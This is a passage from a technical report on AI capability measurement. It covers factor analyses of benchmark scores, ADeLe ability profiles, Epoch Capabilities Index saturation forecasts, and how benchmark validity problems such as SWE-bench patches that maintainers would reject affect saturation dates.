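| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the factor peaked while every developer was improving models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. It declined as developers began to specialise, especially once some models could reason at length before answering.

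The 64% figure is too uncertain to support this, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer notes that parallel analysis, the usual comparison with random data, cannot be applied to so few. When he shuffled the scores of the third era's seven models to remove any relationship between the tests, the first component still captured 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often.

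The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, rests on somewhat more data, and it is slightly larger (92% to 77%) with GPQA Diamond added to the other four tests. Krakauer attributes it to real divergence between models, arguing that a six-month era leaves little time for all of them to improve together. But some of the drop may come from comparing a long era with a short one. His second era lasted thirteen months and includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in his five-test analysis, and GPT-4, which was more than halfway up the scale from that model to the best one. A wider range of systems raises the correlations between tests even if the underlying abilities stay the same.

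The drop disappears when Krakauer pools the models. He added them one by one in order of release and found that the first component on the four tests always explained more than 90% of the variance. That share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A recent decline is still possible, because the gap between old and new models accounts for most of the variance in a pooled sample. But *One Capability or Many?* found a share of 79.4% among recent leading systems, which makes a general fall to 64% unlikely.

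He also reports that the general factor rotated by 6.4 degrees, meaning that the weights of the tests shifted, when the model DeepSeek V3 entered the five-test sample. The factor stayed almost the same, since the cosine between its old and new directions is 0.994, where 1 would mean identical weights. He nevertheless considers the change his most consequential result and links it to models' growing use of tools.

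### How saturation can imitate a weaker factor

By the third era, models averaged 80% on Krakauer's five tests, up from 59% in the second, and several of the tests were close to saturation. He points out that saturation removes variance and makes a test useless for factor analysis. Saturation could therefore have caused the decline, but he did not check whether it did.

Suppose a group of systems takes several tests of 100 questions, and a single capability determines each system's chance of success. Around a score of 50%, the middle of the item response curve, differences in capability might spread the scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, while luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. Around a score of 95%, the curve is only 0.19 times as steep, so the same differences in capability spread the scores by only 1.9 points. The variation from luck shrinks less, to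 2.2 points.

| | Average score 50% | Average score 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Spread due to capability | 10 points | 1.9 points |
| Spread due to luck | 5 points | 2.2 points |
| Correlation between two tests | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Share of first component, four tests | 85% | 57% |

The correlation r between any two tests is again the capability variance divided by the total variance. With four equally correlated tests, the first component captures (1 + 3r)/4 of the variance. Its share falls by 28 percentage points here, even though there is only one capability throughout.

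The match between the correlation near the ceiling and the average in Krakauer's last era is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Three of his four tests have more than a thousand questions, so luck would affect them less than it does here. But his scores come from developers' reports and other sources that did not all run the tests in the same way. The wording of a prompt can shift a score by a point or two, which hardly matters when scores range from 30% to 80% but can reorder systems that all score about 95%.

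Saturation plausibly contributed to the decline, but nobody has measured by how much. Repeating the analysis on tests where scores were still in the middle of the range would help, as would running each test several times to estimate the noise.

### What remains after removing the general factor

Krakauer next subtracted the first component from the scores of the 19 models with results on all five tests. Two pairs of tests were still positively correlated in the remaining scores. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which he calls the reasoning cluster, had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, which he calls the execution cluster, had a correlation of 0.53. Correlations between the two clusters were mostly strongly negative, down to −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

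Subtracting the first component would by itself produce most of the negative correlations that Krakauer takes as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. The five tests have nearly equal weights in that component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. A model that is above its average on some tests must then be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts on each of k tests, their average correlation must be about −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests and close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

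The clusters themselves have better support because they also appear in an analysis without this artefact. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and correlated the models' distances from the line between tests. All the correlations were positive. GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47.

But "reasoning" and "execution" may be the wrong names. GSM8K and HumanEval are also the easier tests of the five, and MATH and GPQA Diamond are the harder ones. Tests of similar difficulty can cluster even if they all measure a single capability. For example, an easy test might have a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 3, both with a discrimination of 1, and three systems might have capabilities of 0, 2 and 4.

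| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

The easy test score rises more between the first and second systems, while the hard test score rises more between the second and third. Principal component analysis fits scores with straight lines, so it represents this curve as a second dimension that separates easy tests from hard ones. Analysing log-odds, as Kearns did with other data, would remove the curve and show whether the clusters remain.

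The reasoning cluster was also unstable. After each era's own first component was removed, the remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second era to 0.13 in the third. Each era had seven models, so the drop may reflect specialisation or noise. Parallel analysis supported only one factor in every sample Krakauer could test. Epoch AI's second component, which separates Claude from other models, barely exceeded chance.

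### Starting from a list of abilities

Factor analysis can find only the differences present in the models and tests it is applied to. Some researchers therefore choose the abilities first and then measure each one.

In psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory lists human cognitive abilities, drawing on decades of factor analyses of test scores. It has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) builds on this theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). Krakauer summarises the definition as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

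Hendrycks and colleagues combine results in the theory's categories into a single percentage, which doesn't show how a system did in each category. If the categories count equally, a system with full marks in half of them and none in the rest would get 50%, and so would a system with half marks in all of them. The first system might be excellent at mathematics but unable to remember yesterday's work, while the second might be mediocre at everything.

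A list of abilities drawn from human data may also divide machine abilities in the wrong places. For example, the scores that Ilić and Gignac analysed did not separate into the four human abilities they had expected. The theory behind the list has a general factor at the top, so using it does not imply that the broad abilities are unrelated.

The OECD published its own scales in June 2025. They cover nine areas, including language, vision and social interaction, and experts decide which level current AI has reached in each. The ADeLe Team considers this simpler approach useful for policymakers but less robust than calculating levels from test results. However, experts can also judge abilities for which no good benchmark exists.

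### How ADeLe builds an ability profile

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", does calculate them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's five steps.

1. **Write the scales.** Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, each running from level 0 (none) to 5 or above. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, or how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need.
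2. **Rate the questions.** The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated on average at 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.
3. **Test the system.** The system answers all the questions.
4. **Select questions for each scale.** To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand exceeds the demand for natural science.
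5. **Fit a curve.** They plot the system's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, 3,785 questions passed the selection for natural science. The curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, so the model should answer about half of the questions at that level correctly, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

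Separate ratings help show why a question is hard. If the Hundred Sums asked for ten additions at a time and gave a mark only when all ten were right, a system with a 95% chance on each addition would succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). In ADeLe, the volume rating would rise, but the quantitative reasoning rating would stay the same because the arithmetic would be no harder.

An ability score also depends less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of its natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that copying the hardest ones 500 times would lower the model's average to below 40%. Its success rate at each difficulty level would not change, and its ability score would still be 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

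The method's weakest step is selecting questions. A question at level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in physics counts towards mathematics. If a system knows the mathematics but not the physics, it will fail the question, which lowers its mathematics score. This will happen more often the more uneven a system's abilities are, so the method may make them look more even than they are.

Scores above 5 need particular care because they reflect an assumption as well as the answers. The scale has no upper limit, but the questions stop at "5 or above", so Zhou and colleagues assume a success rate of zero at level 20 and give this assumption half the total weight when fitting the curve.

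### What the profiles and predictions show

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, but models that reason step by step before answering did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. Even small models with 7 billion parameters, trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, had some of this advantage. The result for understanding other minds comes from only about 300 questions.

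This is better evidence for separate abilities than the number of factors in any sample. Developers apparently have to do different things to improve a model's knowledge and its reasoning. Burnell and colleagues' result on instruction tuning and Hardy and colleagues' result on chat templates suggest the same. However, none of the three was a controlled experiment. All 18 scores were also very low for the oldest models and high for OpenAI's o1, so the abilities can respond differently to training and still rise together over the years.

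Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 ratings plus one for how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with a fine-tuned language model and a predictor based on average word meanings, both of which used the text of the question. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that a question the model answered correctly received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. A predictor that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 0.5.

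| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks, but they worsened less on new benchmarks. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates. Results were weaker for reasoning models. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think the drops on new benchmarks come mainly from training questions that cover too few combinations of demands, but also from a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

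Good predictions from many ratings do not show that systems have many abilities. On the single-scale account, a question's difficulty can still depend on several factors, including the knowledge it requires, the number of steps and the length of the text. If these factors had the same relative weights for every system, each question would have one difficulty and each system one capability, and the ratings would still predict well. The construct-specific account requires the weights to differ between systems, so that a question is hard for one system and easy for another of similar overall strength. The different profiles of large models and reasoning models suggest that they do.

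Zhou and colleagues predicted results almost as well with six of the eighteen scales as with all of them, so eighteen is not a finding about how many abilities exist. The ADeLe Team says the initial list of dimensions matters little if researchers then test which ones predict results, but it reports that predictions from a single dimension were much poorer.

### Tests borrowed from neuropsychology

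Most of the evidence so far comes from standard benchmarks, which may be too alike to reveal separate abilities. In the study of 156 models where one factor explained 75% of the variance, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, all ten benchmarks depended heavily on that factor. The loadings ran from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, who carried out the study, suspected that the benchmarks all measured much the same thing. They built a new one, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people:

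- **Raven's matrices** show a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the test-taker has to find the rule and fill the gap.
- **Spatial working memory** involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any that cannot contain one.
- **Wisconsin card sorting** requires matching cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning.

Each NeuroCognition test came in text and image versions. Across ten models, the average score on NeuroCognition correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. So scores mostly followed general capability even on tasks that developers had little reason to train for, as Epoch AI's "deep" explanation predicts.

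The image version of Raven's matrices was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. Across the published results for each pattern type, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 49% correct, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 40% and GPT-5 at 28%. Scores did correlate at 0.87 with those on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, so the two tests seem to measure a separate ability for abstract visual reasoning.

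The samples are too small to be sure. With ten models and a measured correlation of 0.09, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The link to ARC-AGI-2 is based on six models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, whose 31% on that test was three times the next best score.

The comparison with people shows sharper differences. In an earlier study by other researchers, people solved 81% of the image matrices. Nine people who tried the text version scored only 43% on its multiple-choice form. GPT-5 did the reverse, scoring 54% on the text and 28% on the images.

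In the box-searching test, 11 people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, yet GPT-5 scored only 0.63 on the hard image version. Adding a text description of the same boxes raised its score to 0.99, which suggests that it struggled to work from the picture. Several weaker models scored close to zero on the images.

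Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh also ranked the versions of the box and card tests by how difficult they were for each person and each model. Two people's rankings typically correlated at 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.79 and GPT-5's at 0.72, while the correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. As AI systems become more capable, what is difficult for them may come to match what is difficult for people, but two models are too few to establish this.

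### Uneven abilities and rough rankings

Results like GPT-5's on the matrices fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view of AI as a "strange" intelligence. They objected that any single score gives each ability an arbitrary weight.

One can accept this and still rank AI systems, provided their abilities are correlated. Suppose two people rank systems on the same three tests, with scores rescaled to equal variance. One gives the tests weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the other gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the two overall scores correlate at

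(0.17 + 0.83r) / (0.66 + 0.34r).

The table applies this to the average correlation among the eight tests for which Krakauer had enough overlapping scores (0.82), to the average correlation in his last era (0.43), and to unrelated tests. The last column assumes scores follow a normal curve.

| Correlation between tests | Correlation between the two overall scores | How often the two people agree on which of two systems is better |
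|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.43 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 0 | 0.26 | 58% |

Two people with nearly opposite priorities would therefore agree most of the time about which of two models from different years is better. They would agree less often about models from the same period if those models' abilities are as weakly correlated as in Krakauer's last era. For someone choosing between this year's leading systems, the weight given to each ability matters a good deal, and a profile of separate scores is more useful than the overall score.

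The reply does not apply to comparisons between AI and people. On Raven's matrices, GPT-5 would rank first if text mattered most, but far below humans if images did.

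## When a test saturates if capability is one scale, and if it is several

If all test scores reflect a single capability, a test's difficulty and discrimination determine when it will saturate. If they reflect several abilities, the date also depends on which abilities the test requires and how fast each one is growing. The Epoch Capabilities Index places about 200 AI systems and dozens of benchmarks on one scale, which makes it possible to try the single-scale calculation on real data.

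### How the index joins tests together

The index uses the item response curve, score = σ(α(C − D)). Researchers observe only the scores and must estimate every C, D and α from them at once.

They can do this only if some systems have taken both easy and hard tests. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have an α of 1. System A takes only the easy test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that test's difficulty, since σ(1) = 0.73. System B takes only the hard test and scores 27%, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty. We can't yet tell which system is more capable. But a third system, M, takes both tests and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. That puts M two units above the easy test's difficulty and two below the hard test's, so the tests are four units apart. B is therefore two units more capable than A, although its score was much lower.

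Without M, adding the same amount to B's capability and to the hard test's difficulty would not change any predicted score. M's scores also have to be away from the flat ends of the curve, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. GPT-5 mini is a suitable link because, in Epoch AI's data, it scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath.

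The original version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They started with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1. A standard algorithm then adjusted these numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding 5 to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every α, so they also had to fix the zero and the unit by convention. They gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

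The current version keeps the curve but uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number it estimates. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so the fit does not assume that newer systems are better. Epoch AI refits all the values together when new scores arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

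### The state of the index and its record as a forecast

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 is first at 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the order is uncertain. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models that do not reason step by step, it rose by 6 points a year.

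Straight-line forecasts from the index have done fairly well, except when reasoning models arrived. To test the hardest case, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before those models arrived. The forecast slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

We can check their 2025 estimate of the growth rate, 0.55 units a year on their own scale, against a later model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 index points a year. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and ten months of growth at that rate would give a score of about 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method and the set of benchmarks.

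The record did not rise for at least two months after June. By mid-August, Epoch AI's trend line was at 164.5, two points above the record. That gap equals about seven weeks of progress and is well within the normal scatter. The line predicts a score of about 169 for a record-setting model released in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. The data behind the line does not include GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

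### Saturation dates on one scale

To find the capability at which a test reaches a given score p, one turns the curve around:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α.

For a score of 95% the logarithm is 2.94, so a system needs C = D + 2.94/α. For 90% it is 2.20 and for 10% it is −2.20. The climb from 10% to 90% therefore requires 4.39/α units of capability. If capability grows by g units a year, the climb takes

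4.39 / (αg) years.

The 95% threshold for saturation is chosen for convenience. On a test with a floor or a ceiling, it means 95% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty on the index, but the formulas give them very different futures.

| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty D | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Discrimination α | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Capability needed for 95% | 159.4 | 182.2 |
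| Climb from 10% to 90% at 14 points a year | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |
| The same climb at 6 points a year | 3.5 years | 9.2 years |

GPT-5.5 Pro took the record past 159.4 in April 2026. At 14 points a year, the record would reach 182 around November 2027. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. At the current pace, saturating in one year or three corresponds to an α of about 0.31 or 0.10, respectively.

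A test reaches 95% when capability equals D + 2.94/α, where D is the test's difficulty and α is its discrimination, so a harder test can saturate before an easier one. A test with a difficulty of 150 and ARC-AGI's discrimination would reach 95% at a capability of 164. A test with a difficulty of 140 and WeirdML's discrimination would reach it at 177, almost a year later, although systems would start succeeding on this easier test much sooner than on the harder one.

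Test designers can partly control when a test saturates. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark made of questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive over a narrow range of capability. A benchmark with easy and hard questions covers a wide range and takes longer to saturate, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

The formulas are least reliable for new, hard tests, which are the ones people most want to forecast. Suppose a system with a capability of 150 scores 2% on a new test. That score alone isn't enough to determine both the test's α and its difficulty. If α is 0.21, the difficulty is about 169 and systems will reach 95% in 2.3 years at the current pace. If α is 0.08, the difficulty is about 199 and it will take 6.1 years.

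Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks because most of the scores came from the flat bottom of the curve. The rapid rise in scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems is consistent with their suspicion. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, the best Claude model scored below 10% on them in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the model of that name. The rise from below 10% to 88% was unusually steep partly because Anthropic was catching up. Claude Fable 5 is 12.5 index points above Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the low score, and that gap equals about eleven months of progress at the frontier.

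The predicted saturation date also depends on the shape of the curve near the top. In cross-validation, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as the S-curve. A line with the same slope as the S-curve at the midpoint reaches 95% at D + 1.8/α instead of D + 2.94/α, which would make the date for WeirdML about a year earlier. All these dates also assume that index points are equal steps in capability, which is open to dispute.

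### Two abilities that grow at different rates

With two abilities, the date a test saturates depends on how it combines them. Suppose both abilities start at 0, and the fast one grows by 3 units a year and the slow one by 0.5. Difficulty is 2 and α is 1 for each ability. A test of the fast ability alone reaches 90% after 1.4 years, when 3t − 2 = 2.20.

If every task requires both abilities, and success on the two parts is otherwise independent, the chances multiply:

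score = σ(3t − 2) × σ(0.5t − 2).

After two years the first factor is close to 1, so the score depends almost entirely on the slow ability. The score reaches 90% when 0.5t − 2 = 2.20, after 8.4 years. A system that writes excellent code but often loses track of a long task might be in this position on tests of long programming projects.

Another test might have 80% of tasks that need only the fast ability and 20% that need only the slow one. Its score is then a weighted average:

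score = 0.8σ(3t − 2) + 0.2σ(0.5t − 2).

| Years | Fast ability alone | Slow ability alone | Every task needs both | 80% fast tasks, 20% slow tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 18% | 13% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 27% | 26% | 84% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 100% | 73% | 73% | 95% |
| 8 | 100% | 88% | 88% | 98% |

After two years the system scores 84% on the mixed test but still fails nearly three-quarters of the slow tasks, so the total makes its competence look broader than it is. The total also leads to poor forecasts. A single S-curve fitted to the scores at the start and after one year predicts 95% after about two years, but the system takes 6.2 years to reach it.

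In a third kind of test, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. A system might answer a science question by recalling the result or by working it out. If each ability counts for half, the score is σ(1.75t − 2), which reaches 90% after 2.4 years. A single capability growing by 1.75 units a year would produce the same curve.

With the same two abilities, scores on a test can therefore reach 90% in 2.4, 4 or 8.4 years. The construct-specific account predicts late saturation only when a test contains tasks that can't be solved without an ability that improves slowly.

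### Where the predictions differ

| | Single-scale account | Construct-specific account |
|---|---|---|
| Order of saturation | The same for every developer's systems | Can differ between developers, depending on which abilities they improve |
| Plateaus | A score keeps rising as long as scores on tests of similar difficulty and discrimination rise | A score can stall below the ceiling while similar tests saturate |
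| New tests | Old results predict scores on a new test once its difficulty and discrimination are known | Old results predict scores only if the new test needs the same abilities |
| Changes of pace | Faster growth affects every test that is not too easy or too hard | Faster growth affects only the tests that need the improved ability |

#### Order of saturation

The order seems to vary a little between developers. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with the scores the fitted curves predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a geography test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

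These exceptions are small compared with the overall fit. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability explained 81% of the variance on average. But the sample covered years of progress, which makes any single scale fit better.

#### Plateaus

A score can stall even if capability is one scale, so a stall is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it seems. If 80% of a test's questions are easy and 20% are very hard, the score will rise to about 80% and stay there until systems can answer the hard ones. Errors in the answer key can also stall a score at that level. To tell these cases apart, researchers must check which questions the systems fail and whether those questions are sound.

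#### New tests

A new test has two unknowns, D and α. Scores from two systems determine both, so the third system's score is the first that can contradict the single-scale account.

The hardest FrontierMath problems show how weak that check can be. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, and their index values are 158.7 and 162.5. A curve through these two points has an α of about 0.23 and a difficulty of 154, and it predicts a score of 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder puts the actual score below 10%. The gap could reflect the relative weakness in mathematics that Epoch AI found in most generations of Claude. But if GPT-5.5's true capability were 160, which is well within its 90% interval, the predicted score for Opus 4.5 would be about 7%, consistent with the reported result. The low score may also come from the version of FrontierMath that still had errors in its answer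 key.

Another check gave some support to the single-scale account. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from nine recent benchmarks that developers report and ten that they don't. If abilities were separate and developers trained mainly for the tests they report, models should look much stronger on the reported benchmarks. They looked only 0.12 units stronger, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and chance could easily explain the difference. But with so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

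#### Changes of pace

The acceleration of 2024 is the clearest departure from a single scale. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to early results and tested how well each predicted later ones. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on three of four measures: the index itself, a mathematics index and the length of software tasks that AI can complete. On these three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML.

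If capability is one scale and progress on it sped up, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too. Epoch AI suggests they may not have because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. That would fit the construct-specific account. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speedup.

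### Why total scores often cannot decide

The two accounts can agree on every score. In the example with 80% fast tasks and 20% slow tasks, someone who believes in a single capability could say that it grows by 3 units a year, and that the slow tasks have a difficulty of 12 and an α of 1/6. Their score is then

σ((3t − 12) / 6) = σ(0.5t − 2),

which is exactly the formula for the slow ability. The two descriptions give the same total and the same score on each group of tasks in every year. More years of the same data would not help.

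Only a system with an unusual mix of abilities could show whether capability is one scale or several. After two years, a typical system in the example has a fast ability of 6 and a slow ability of 1. Suppose another developer builds a system with a fast ability of 3 and a slow ability of 4. It scores 73% on the fast tasks and 88% on the slow tasks, while the typical system scores 98% and 27%. No single capability can produce this reversal. Overall, the second system scores 76% and the typical system 84%, so anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that the second system was a little weaker.

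Such systems may be rare, since most developers want their models to be good at everything. Epoch AI looks for unevenness with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model that scores 160 overall. Because Epoch AI scales these indices to match the overall one, they can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall score, but not whether AI in general is further advanced in mathematics than in programming.

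Combining more tests into one index does not solve the problem, because the meaning of C depends on which tests go in. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, argues that the mix has shifted. Many new benchmarks since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they are about 1.5 times as discriminating as older ones. Adding them may have tilted the index towards the strengths of reasoning models, so part of the acceleration may come from the choice of tests.

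The essay calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. The explanation would account for why WeirdML, a single test with low discrimination, shows no acceleration. But it too requires more than one ability, because an index can tilt towards reasoning only if reasoning is partly separate from what the older tests measured.

Fitting several abilities at once avoids having to choose a single mix, but it requires far more data. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives every AI system and every group of humans four abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a test needs all its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure never converged. The first version predicted left-out scores much better than a model with a single capability did. That comparison included humans and tests that are easy for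 humans, which a single scale was already known to fit badly, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from differences between AI systems.

Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each test-taker. At first, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities that explained the scores equally well. The researchers got a consistent set only after they assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones.

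The four abilities were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and answering the kinds of questions found in older benchmarks. In the main forecast, AI has already passed every human group in science, will match domain experts at puzzles by spring 2027, and will pass a committee of such experts at agentic work by mid-2027. But four of the ten final runs fit the scores just as well while placing the human groups differently, which moved some dates by months and others by years. In those four runs, the best AI systems had not yet passed the average human at puzzles.

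The researchers made no forecast for the fourth ability. The benchmarks that best define it have not been run on models newer than mid-2024, and most of the models last tested already scored around 90%. When developers drop saturated tests, the index loses some of the overlap needed to connect old systems with new ones.

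## How validity affects when a benchmark saturates

The saturation dates in the previous section are based on the assumption that scores depend on the ability the test was designed to measure. A system's score may reach the top early if it can earn marks without that ability, and late or never if it has the ability but loses marks for other reasons.

A simple formula covers both errors. Suppose a system can really do a share p of the tasks. It wrongly passes a share f of the tasks it can't do, and wrongly fails a share m of the tasks it can do. Then

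score = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

Wrong passes keep the score from falling below f, and wrong failures keep it from rising above 1 − m. The table shows how each error affects a test with ARC-AGI's discrimination of 0.21 when capability grows by 14 index points a year. The months are counted from when the system can do half the tasks.

| Wrong passes (f) | Wrong failures (m) | Months until the score is 90% | Tasks the system can really do by then |
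|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 44% | 0 | 6 | 82% |
| 0 | 5% | 12 | 95% |
| 0 | 16% | never | – |

The rates of 44% for wrong passes and 16% for wrong failures are rough estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and are derived below. When a score nears the top, few tasks remain that the system can't do, so wrongly passing 44% of them brings saturation forward by only three months (on WeirdML's flatter curve, it would be seven). Wrong failures affect the tasks the system can do, which by then are nearly all of them, and a 16% rate keeps the score at or below 84% permanently.

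### Tests that leave out part of the ability

A test can also contain the wrong tasks, even if it scores every task correctly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard term, construct underrepresentation, for measures that cover only part of the performance they are meant to assess.

If the part of an ability that a test leaves out is harder than the part it covers, the test saturates early. Suppose an ability has an easy half and a hard half, and systems master the hard half 12 months after the easy half. At the pace in the table, systems reach 90% on a test with only easy tasks after 9 months. They would score 61% on a complete test at that point and reach 90% after 18 months. If the missing part is easier, the test saturates later than a complete one would.

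In each SWE-bench Verified task, an AI system gets a real bug report from an open-source project and the code from before the fix. Automated tests then check the system's patch, or change to the code. In an actual project, a maintainer would also review the patch and decide whether to merge it, but the benchmark leaves out this step.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68.

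After this adjustment, the systems' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

The study is less clear about timing. Success by the maintainers' standard rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap may not be widening. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard.

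### Shortcuts

Some patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests are wrong. Developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and they had no reason to guard against every way a different fix could be wrong.

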